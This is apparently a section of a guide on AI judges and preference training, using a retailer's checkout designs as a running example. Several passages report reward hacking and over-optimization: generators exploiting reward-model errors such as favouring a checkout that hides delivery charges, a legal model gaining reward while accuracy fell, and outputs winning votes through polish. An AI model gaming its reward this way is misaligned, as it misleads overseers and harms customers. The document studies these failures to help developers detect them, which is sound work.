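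1. At least three people and the model judge the same 50 to 100 items.
2. The organisers leave out one person. On each item, they compare how well the model and that person match everyone else.
3. They count how often the model did at least as well as the person, and how often the person did at least as well as the model.
4. They test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance for the model's lower cost.
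5. They repeat this for each person. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose five designers and a model judge 100 pairs of checkouts. Compared with one of the designers, the model matches the other four better on 16 pairs, worse on 22 and equally well on 62. The model therefore does at least as well as the designer on 78% of pairs, and the designer does at least as well as the model on 84%. Calderon and colleagues use an allowance of 20 points for experts, 15 for skilled workers and 10 for crowd workers. The six-point shortfall has a standard error of about six points, so the model would probably win with an allowance of 20 points and would certainly not with 10. The verdict can therefore depend on what the organisers think a designer's time is worth, so they should set the allowance before seeing the results.

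The researchers tried six models on ten datasets, and on nine of the datasets at least one model passed with some form of instructions. Results also varied within a dataset. For photographs of skin lesions, every model tested passed on questions about colour but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. A design panel should likewise test a model on each quality the panel cares about, since a model may be good at judging contrast but bad at judging whether a page is confusing.

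This test needs the same people to judge every item, which many panels can't arrange. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to panels whose members see different items. It repeatedly draws three human verdicts per item, replaces one with the model's, and compares the agreement before and after. The model passes if the increase in disagreement is reliably no more than 10%. In DesignPref, for example, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.248, so disagreement (1 minus alpha) was 0.752 and would be allowed to rise by about 0.075. The mixed panel's alpha would have to be reliably above 0.173.

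With standard instructions, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35.3%). Choosing the best of up to five sets of instructions for each model raised this to 47.3%, though trying more sets also gives a model more chances to pass by luck. Models could fail even where people agreed closely. In a dataset about loneliness, agreement among people (alpha) was 0.90, but replacing one of them with a model cut it to 0.61 at best.

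One dataset of small photographs had known right answers, so the researchers could check whether the test gave the right results. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and instructions that were at least as accurate as the people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

Passing the test means little when people barely agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, because there was hardly any agreement for it to reduce. Omar and colleagues therefore advise using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. DesignPref narrowly meets this threshold, but the rankings in the designers' TASTE dataset have an alpha of about 0.19, slightly below it.

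A model can also pass the test by following the majority's taste. The researchers simulated a panel in which a larger and a smaller group wanted different things. A model that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the panel. If a third of the retailer's customers like dense pages, the retailer should run the test separately on judges who share that preference.

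A judge that passes the test can still become unreliable later, as the Remote Labor Index's judge shows. The retailer should repeat the test whenever it adopts a new design tool or changes the judge.

### Correcting a model judge with a human sample

A model judge that fails such a test can still be useful if the retailer measures its error and corrects for it. The model judges everything, people judge a random sample of the same work, and the organisers add the average difference:

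corrected result = model's average on all the work + average of (human − model) on the sample

Suppose the model approves 18% of the checkouts, and on the sample the human approval rate is 11 percentage points lower than the model's. The corrected rate is then 18 − 11 = 7%. This is close to what happened with GPT-5.5 on the Remote Labor Index, where the gap was nearly 12 points. Calderon and colleagues cite several methods of this kind, including prediction-powered inference.

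The correction removes the model's average error, whatever its cause, provided the sample is random. If designers review only the checkouts that look interesting, the difference they find may not apply to the rest.

When the model has judged far more checkouts than people have, the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the sample. The standard error is then s/√n, where n is the number of checkouts in the sample and s is the standard deviation of the differences between the human and model verdicts. Suppose people and the model both approve 5% of checkouts, only the model approves another 13%, and only people approve another 2%. These figures match the rates above and give an s of 0.37.

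| Checkouts in the human sample | Standard error after correction | Approximate 95% interval | Standard error using the human verdicts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.7 points | 0% to 14% | 2.6 points |
| 400 | 1.9 points | 3% to 11% | 1.3 points |
| 1,600 | 0.9 points | 5% to 9% | 0.6 points |

Halving the error takes four times as many human verdicts. The last column shows that the retailer would get a more precise answer by ignoring the model and using the sample's own approval rate. The model is wrong so often that correcting for its errors adds more noise than its verdicts remove.

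A refinement avoids this by giving the model's scores less weight when they track people's verdicts poorly. The best weight here is about a quarter, which makes 100 human verdicts worth about 117, so the model saves little human work. The saving grows with the correlation ρ between the model's verdicts and people's, because n human verdicts become worth n / (1 − ρ²). In this example ρ is 0.38. At 0.7, 100 human verdicts would be worth nearly 200, and at 0.9, over 500.

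Each design tool also needs its own sample of human verdicts. The Remote Labor Index's model judge gave scores that were about right on average for the earlier systems, but 10 points too high for Claude Opus 4.8 and nearly 12 points too high for GPT-5.5. A correction based on the earlier systems would have left almost all of the error in the newer systems' scores. The human verdicts must also be sound, which requires several human judges per checkout when the acceptance rate is low.

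The retailer can't tell from a corrected average which checkouts to use. In the example, the model approves 180 out of 1,000, and people would approve only 50 of those. If the retailer only needs some good checkouts, its designers could review just the 180 that the model approved. They would find 50 of the 70 acceptable designs with less than a fifth of the reviewing. They could also check a random sample of the 820 rejected designs to estimate how many good ones the model missed.

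## Training AI systems on a panel's judgements

If none of the AI tools designs checkouts well enough, a developer can use designers' verdicts to train a better one. Training needs far more verdicts than designers can give, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which designs people will prefer. The reward model then scores the tool's work during training.

### From verdicts to rewards

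The usual process works like this:

1. Designers compare two checkouts for the same brief and choose the better one. The brief, the chosen checkout and the rejected one make up a preference pair.
2. The developer trains the reward model to score chosen checkouts higher than rejected ones.
3. The generator, which is the model that designs the checkouts, makes many new ones. The reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring designs more likely.

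The second step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model. For each pair, the reward model gives each checkout a score, and the developer calculates a loss, which is a measure of how badly those scores fit the designer's choice:

loss = −ln P

Here P is the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives the designer's choice, with the scores in place of the strengths.

If the chosen checkout scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.7, P is 62% and the loss is 0.47. If the scores were reversed, P would be 38% and the loss 0.97. Training adjusts the reward model to make the average loss as small as possible.

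The developer should enter every designer's vote, not just the majority's verdict. If three out of five designers prefer the first checkout, the loss is smallest when its score is 0.41 higher than the second's, which correctly reflects a close vote. If the developer enters only the majority's choice, a bigger gap between the scores always gives a smaller loss, so the reward model learns to score the first checkout far higher even though the vote was close.

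In the third step, developers usually add a penalty to keep the generator close to its original behaviour. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), skip the reward model and train the generator directly on the preference pairs.

### Training on designers' feedback

Choosing between two screens may not be the best way for designers to pass on what they know. *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (Wu, Swearngin and colleagues, 2026) compared it with writing comments, marking up a screen with notes, and editing the design, all of which designers already do at work.

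An AI model, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, wrote 32 web pages for each of about 200 descriptions. UIClip, an existing model that scores screenshots, then picked the best eight of each 32, which removed most of the obviously bad pages. Next, 21 designers at a large technology company, with 2 to over 30 years of experience, spent 10.5 minutes on each kind of feedback. They produced 1,460 examples, and each became one preference pair.

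| Feedback | How it became a preference pair | Examples | Researchers who agreed with the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | The screen the designer chose beats the other one | 1,063 | 49.2% |
| Comments | Qwen rewrites the page to follow the comments, and the new version beats the original | 152 | 57.3% |
| Sketches (marks with notes) | The same, but Qwen also gets the piece of code behind each mark | 181 | 63.6% |
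| Edits | The designer's edited version beats the original | 64 | 76.1% |

The last column comes from six members of the research team, who chose the better screen in each pair without knowing which one the designer had favoured.

Wu and colleagues started from UIClip and trained a separate reward model on each kind of feedback. They added pairs that UIClip had labelled, because the designers had seen only the better pages and a reward model also has to recognise bad ones. The reward model then scored about 400,000 new pages, and they trained Qwen to favour the highest-scoring page for each description over a randomly chosen one.

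The same six researchers judged the results in 405 blind comparisons of screenshots. The generators trained on sketches and on edits both beat the original Qwen. The one trained on sketches did best, but the difference between the two wasn't statistically significant. Training on comments or rankings brought no improvement. Every kind of feedback had taken the same amount of designers' time, about 3.7 hours in total, so an hour of sketching improved the generator more than an hour of ranking, even though ranking produced nearly six times as many examples.

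One likely reason is that designers who rank can only choose between designs the generator already makes. If the total price is hard to find on both checkout pages, choosing one doesn't teach the generator to make it prominent. If designers can mark up the page instead, one might ask for the price in a stronger colour and another might move it to a space of its own. Both changes improve on the original, so the two designers' preference pairs don't contradict each other.

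The agreement figures are weaker evidence than they look. Each edited screen was paired with its own unrepaired version, which should make the choice easy, while UIClip had already removed the easiest pairs from the ranking task. When both screens in a ranking pair were poor, designers were asked which would be the better starting point for repairs, whereas the researchers chose the better design. The training results are more convincing. Qwen rewrote the pages for both comments and sketches, so a general preference for rewritten pages can't explain why only the sketches helped. But each pair of generators was compared only about 27 times, and all the judges were on the team that ran the study.

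The reward model trained on 181 sketches also improved two other Qwen models, the better of which beat OpenAI's GPT-5, since superseded, in the judges' votes. Wu and colleagues generated the pages with the same instructions they had used in training, which may have favoured their own models. Because both the reward model and the judges saw only screenshots, a checkout page with a "pay" button that didn't work could have done as well as a working one.

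### A reward model for short stories

For creative writing, developers can get far more preferences from readers' votes than from a panel, though of a weaker kind. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on stories that Reddit users had written in response to prompts, using readers' upvotes as the preferences. Upvotes also reflect an author's reputation, the time of posting and, as on other voting sites, herding.

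The researchers therefore kept only stories with at least 10 upvotes and pairs with a clear difference in votes. The winner had to be the later post, so that it couldn't have won by having more time to collect votes. The longer story originally won 65% of the time, so they also removed pairs until it won only half the time. This left 43,827 pairs for training. Two less carefully filtered sets, with 395,000 and 1.03 million pairs, produced worse reward models, one of which was strongly biased toward longer stories.

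On 2,480 newer pairs, the best reward models predicted the winner 78% of the time, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model judge not trained for the task. Training a reward model to write out its reasoning before choosing lowered its accuracy to 72%.

People only slightly preferred the stories that the reward model selected. Fein and colleagues had two OpenAI models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then asked 46 crowd workers to compare the reward model's highest-ranked story with its lowest-ranked one. The workers chose the highest-ranked story 56.4% of the time. The best and worst of 64 stories should be easy to tell apart, unless the stories were all very similar. The reward model also did poorly on five other writing tests, which mostly use AI-written text and experts' edits. It scored between 47% and 54% on four of them and 67% on the fifth.

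A generator's training depends on how well the reward model scores that generator's own work. A reward model trained on human-written stories may predict people's votes on other human-written stories well but still be unreliable for training an AI writer.

### How training magnifies small errors

A reward model can be right about nearly every pair and still lead the generator to the worst output. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs, which we can imagine as checkouts:

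| Checkout | Share of the generator's output | Real quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and clear | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Cluttered | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Beautiful, but hides the delivery charge | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward model scores beauty slightly too highly. If the developer tested it on random pairs of different checkouts, it would score the better one higher about 92% of the time, because the beautiful checkout seldom appears. But if the generator makes 32 checkouts and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one, there is a 48% chance that it is the beautiful one. Training on checkouts selected this way would make the generator produce the beautiful one more often.

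The classic measurements of over-optimization come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained generators against less accurate copies of it. As training went on, the generators could over-optimize, meaning that the copies' scores kept rising while the gold score levelled off and then fell.

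Newer work shows that tests done before training can miss the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes reward models that reason before they answer. These models did consistently better than others on validation tests, but their advantage shrank and often reversed once developers trained generators against them. In robotics, *CriticHack* (2026) found that a robot's overall success can rise during training while one kind of failure becomes more common. A checkout generator might similarly win more votes overall while hiding the delivery charge more often, so the developer should count serious faults separately.

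Only some errors do this damage. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward that is too high by the same amount for every output still ranks the outputs correctly. An error matters when it favours something the generator can use more of, such as large photographs.

### Polish without substance

A generator can often add polish more easily than it can improve the substance. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a model for legal reasoning on an automatic reward that only approximated what they wanted. Early in training, between steps 15 and 45, the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, on a larger set of 320 questions, the model had gone from right to wrong on 141 and from wrong to right on only 4. Its answers had also become 86 words longer on average, with more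 citations and legal jargon.

The same thing can happen when a developer optimizes a model's prompt instead of the model itself. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites an experiment in which changing the prompt raised the measured quality of a model's written reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had copied the expected wording and was no more precise at identifying defects.

Both results came from automatic measures, so they don't show how easily polish would mislead a panel of people. Llama 4's emoji-filled answers did well on Chatbot Arena, which suggests that the public's votes have a similar weakness. Designers probably wouldn't favour an answer for its emoji, but they could still reward a calm layout without noticing what it leaves out, especially if they judge from a screenshot.

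### Outputs that grow alike

Current AI models design screens that meet the brief but resemble each other. *Design Creativity Bench* (Rusia, Bhole and colleagues, 2026) collected screens from 15 models and from human designers for the same 80 tasks. Each task had two versions with the same purpose but a different industry and content. An automatic measure scored how different any two designs were, from 0 (identical) to 1.

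| Pair of designs | AI models | Human designers |
|---|---|---|
| Same brief, compared with other AI models' designs | 0.592 | 0.764 |
| The two versions of one task | 0.581 | 0.902 |

Even for two unrelated tasks, a model's screens differed by an average of only 0.811, less than the human designs for two versions of the same task. Yet every model met more than 90% of the briefs' requirements, and the best met 99.2%, compared with 98.0% for the people. A panel that judged one screen at a time against its brief would therefore miss how similar a model's screens are.

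The human figures may be somewhat high because the designers adapted published designs from inspiration libraries, and different people may have done the two versions of a task. The study also comes from Kombai, which sells a design tool. Similarity can be useful, since shoppers find a checkout easier if it works like the ones they know. It is more of a problem for a shop that wants to look distinctive. Imteyaz and colleagues warn that AI tools also describe their repeated layouts as tailored to particular users, which makes the repetition harder for a client to notice.

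Training on preferences can reduce variety even if every vote is sound. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows mathematically that the standard methods greatly over-represent the majority's preference. Suppose 60% of judges prefer spacious checkouts and 40% prefer dense ones, and the generator starts by making both equally often. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the fully trained generator would make spacious ones 98% of the time. Judges may also all tend to like what is familiar, which some researchers blame for the sameness of AI-written text.

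Preference training is only part of the cause, though. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed two versions of the open model Olmo 3 through each stage of training. Training to imitate example answers, which comes before preference training, removed 62% of the variety in one version and 38% in the other. DPO then removed a further 4 and 23 points respectively. In creative writing, both versions ended up with 63% less variety than the original model, yet an AI judge preferred their stories to the original's more than 97% of the time, so if the judge was right, individual stories improved even as they became more alike.

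Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, found a similar pattern when larger Olmo models continued stories from *The New Yorker*. Human writers alternate between dwelling on a subject and jumping to a new one. The original model's jumps were already 8% more even than the writers', and the gap rose to 15% after training on examples and about 22% after the later stages. Neither study isolates the effect of human judges, and Rusia and colleagues note that some researchers attribute the sameness to how models first learn to predict text.

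One company's choices can also spread widely. According to Fast Company's *The remarkably human task of giving AI ‘good enough’ taste*, the look of Anthropic's Claude Design is already multiplying across the internet. The article also quotes an executive at Surge, which runs expert panels for AI companies, as saying that the result reflects the taste of whoever manages the data as well as the experts' taste.

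### Fresh verdicts and broader rewards

The best-tested remedy for over-optimization is to collect new verdicts as the generator changes. A reward model trained only on early, mediocre checkouts has little basis for scoring much better or stranger ones later. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training, each time collecting preferences on the latest generator's answers and training a new reward model. Over-optimization decreased, and training each reward model on the preferences from all rounds so far worked much better than using only the newest. Most methods gained little after the third round, and a small amount of over-optimization remained after the fourth.

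In that experiment, a larger reward model simulated the judges, and its preferences counted as the truth. The experiment shows that fresh verdicts help a reward model continue to match its judges' preferences, but not what happens when the judges are wrong. If the retailer's designers all overlook hidden delivery charges, asking them again after each round will only train the reward model to overlook the charges more reliably. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) adds that repeated labelling is expensive and slow.

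Other signals can cover some of what the judges miss. *WebUIProof* (2026) trained website generators on whether the page builds, how it looks, and whether an AI agent can complete tasks on it. No single signal was enough, and combining them gave the most balanced improvement. For one generator, the combination cut the share of pages that failed to build by 20 percentage points, though 36% still failed. *WebGen-R1* (2026) also combined function and appearance, and its reward correlated at 0.76 with three developers' ratings of 101 websites. That is a good start, but the beautiful checkout example shows that a high correlation before training doesn't guarantee a good result after it.

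Gao and colleagues suggest using their AI agent, which clicks through a site before judging its usability, as a reward signal for training interface generators. They trained it on deliberately damaged websites as well as designers' comparisons, so it should be better than a screenshot scorer at penalising actions that users can't undo. It is still unknown how reliable its judgements would be once a generator was trained against them.

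Restoring variety requires different changes. The method in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* produced more varied outputs than standard preference training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that further training could bring a model's variety closer to the right level. A developer could also train separate reward models for individuals or for groups with different tastes, although in DesignPref, personal models predicted designers' choices only slightly better than a shared one.

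### Keeping the final judges separate

A panel whose verdicts were used to train a generator shouldn't also judge whether the training worked, because the generator has learned the panel's preferences, including any mistakes. If the designers on the panel overlook hidden delivery charges, training can make these charges more common, and the panel's approval rate can rise while customers are worse off.

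*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises developers to evaluate the finished system with held-out human judgements, safety tests and deliberate attempts to make it fail. Held-out judgements come from people whose verdicts weren't used in training. These people should also judge responses to new briefs, because the generator may have learned one good answer to each brief it trained on.

If the developer repeatedly uses the held-out judges to choose between versions, those judges gradually become part of the training too. It makes sense to use one group for those choices and save another for a single final test. At five minutes a comparison, detecting a 60% win rate over the old generator costs roughly $2,000, which is affordable for checkouts. For work that takes an hour to judge, the same test would cost twelve times as much.

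Using new designers for the final test removes the effect of the original designers' quirks, but not the effect of beliefs that most designers share. The test should therefore include another kind of evidence, such as a usability test or, if the site has enough traffic, an A/B test. If the designers' approval has risen but more shoppers abandon their baskets, the developer should look for what the designers missed before collecting more of their votes.
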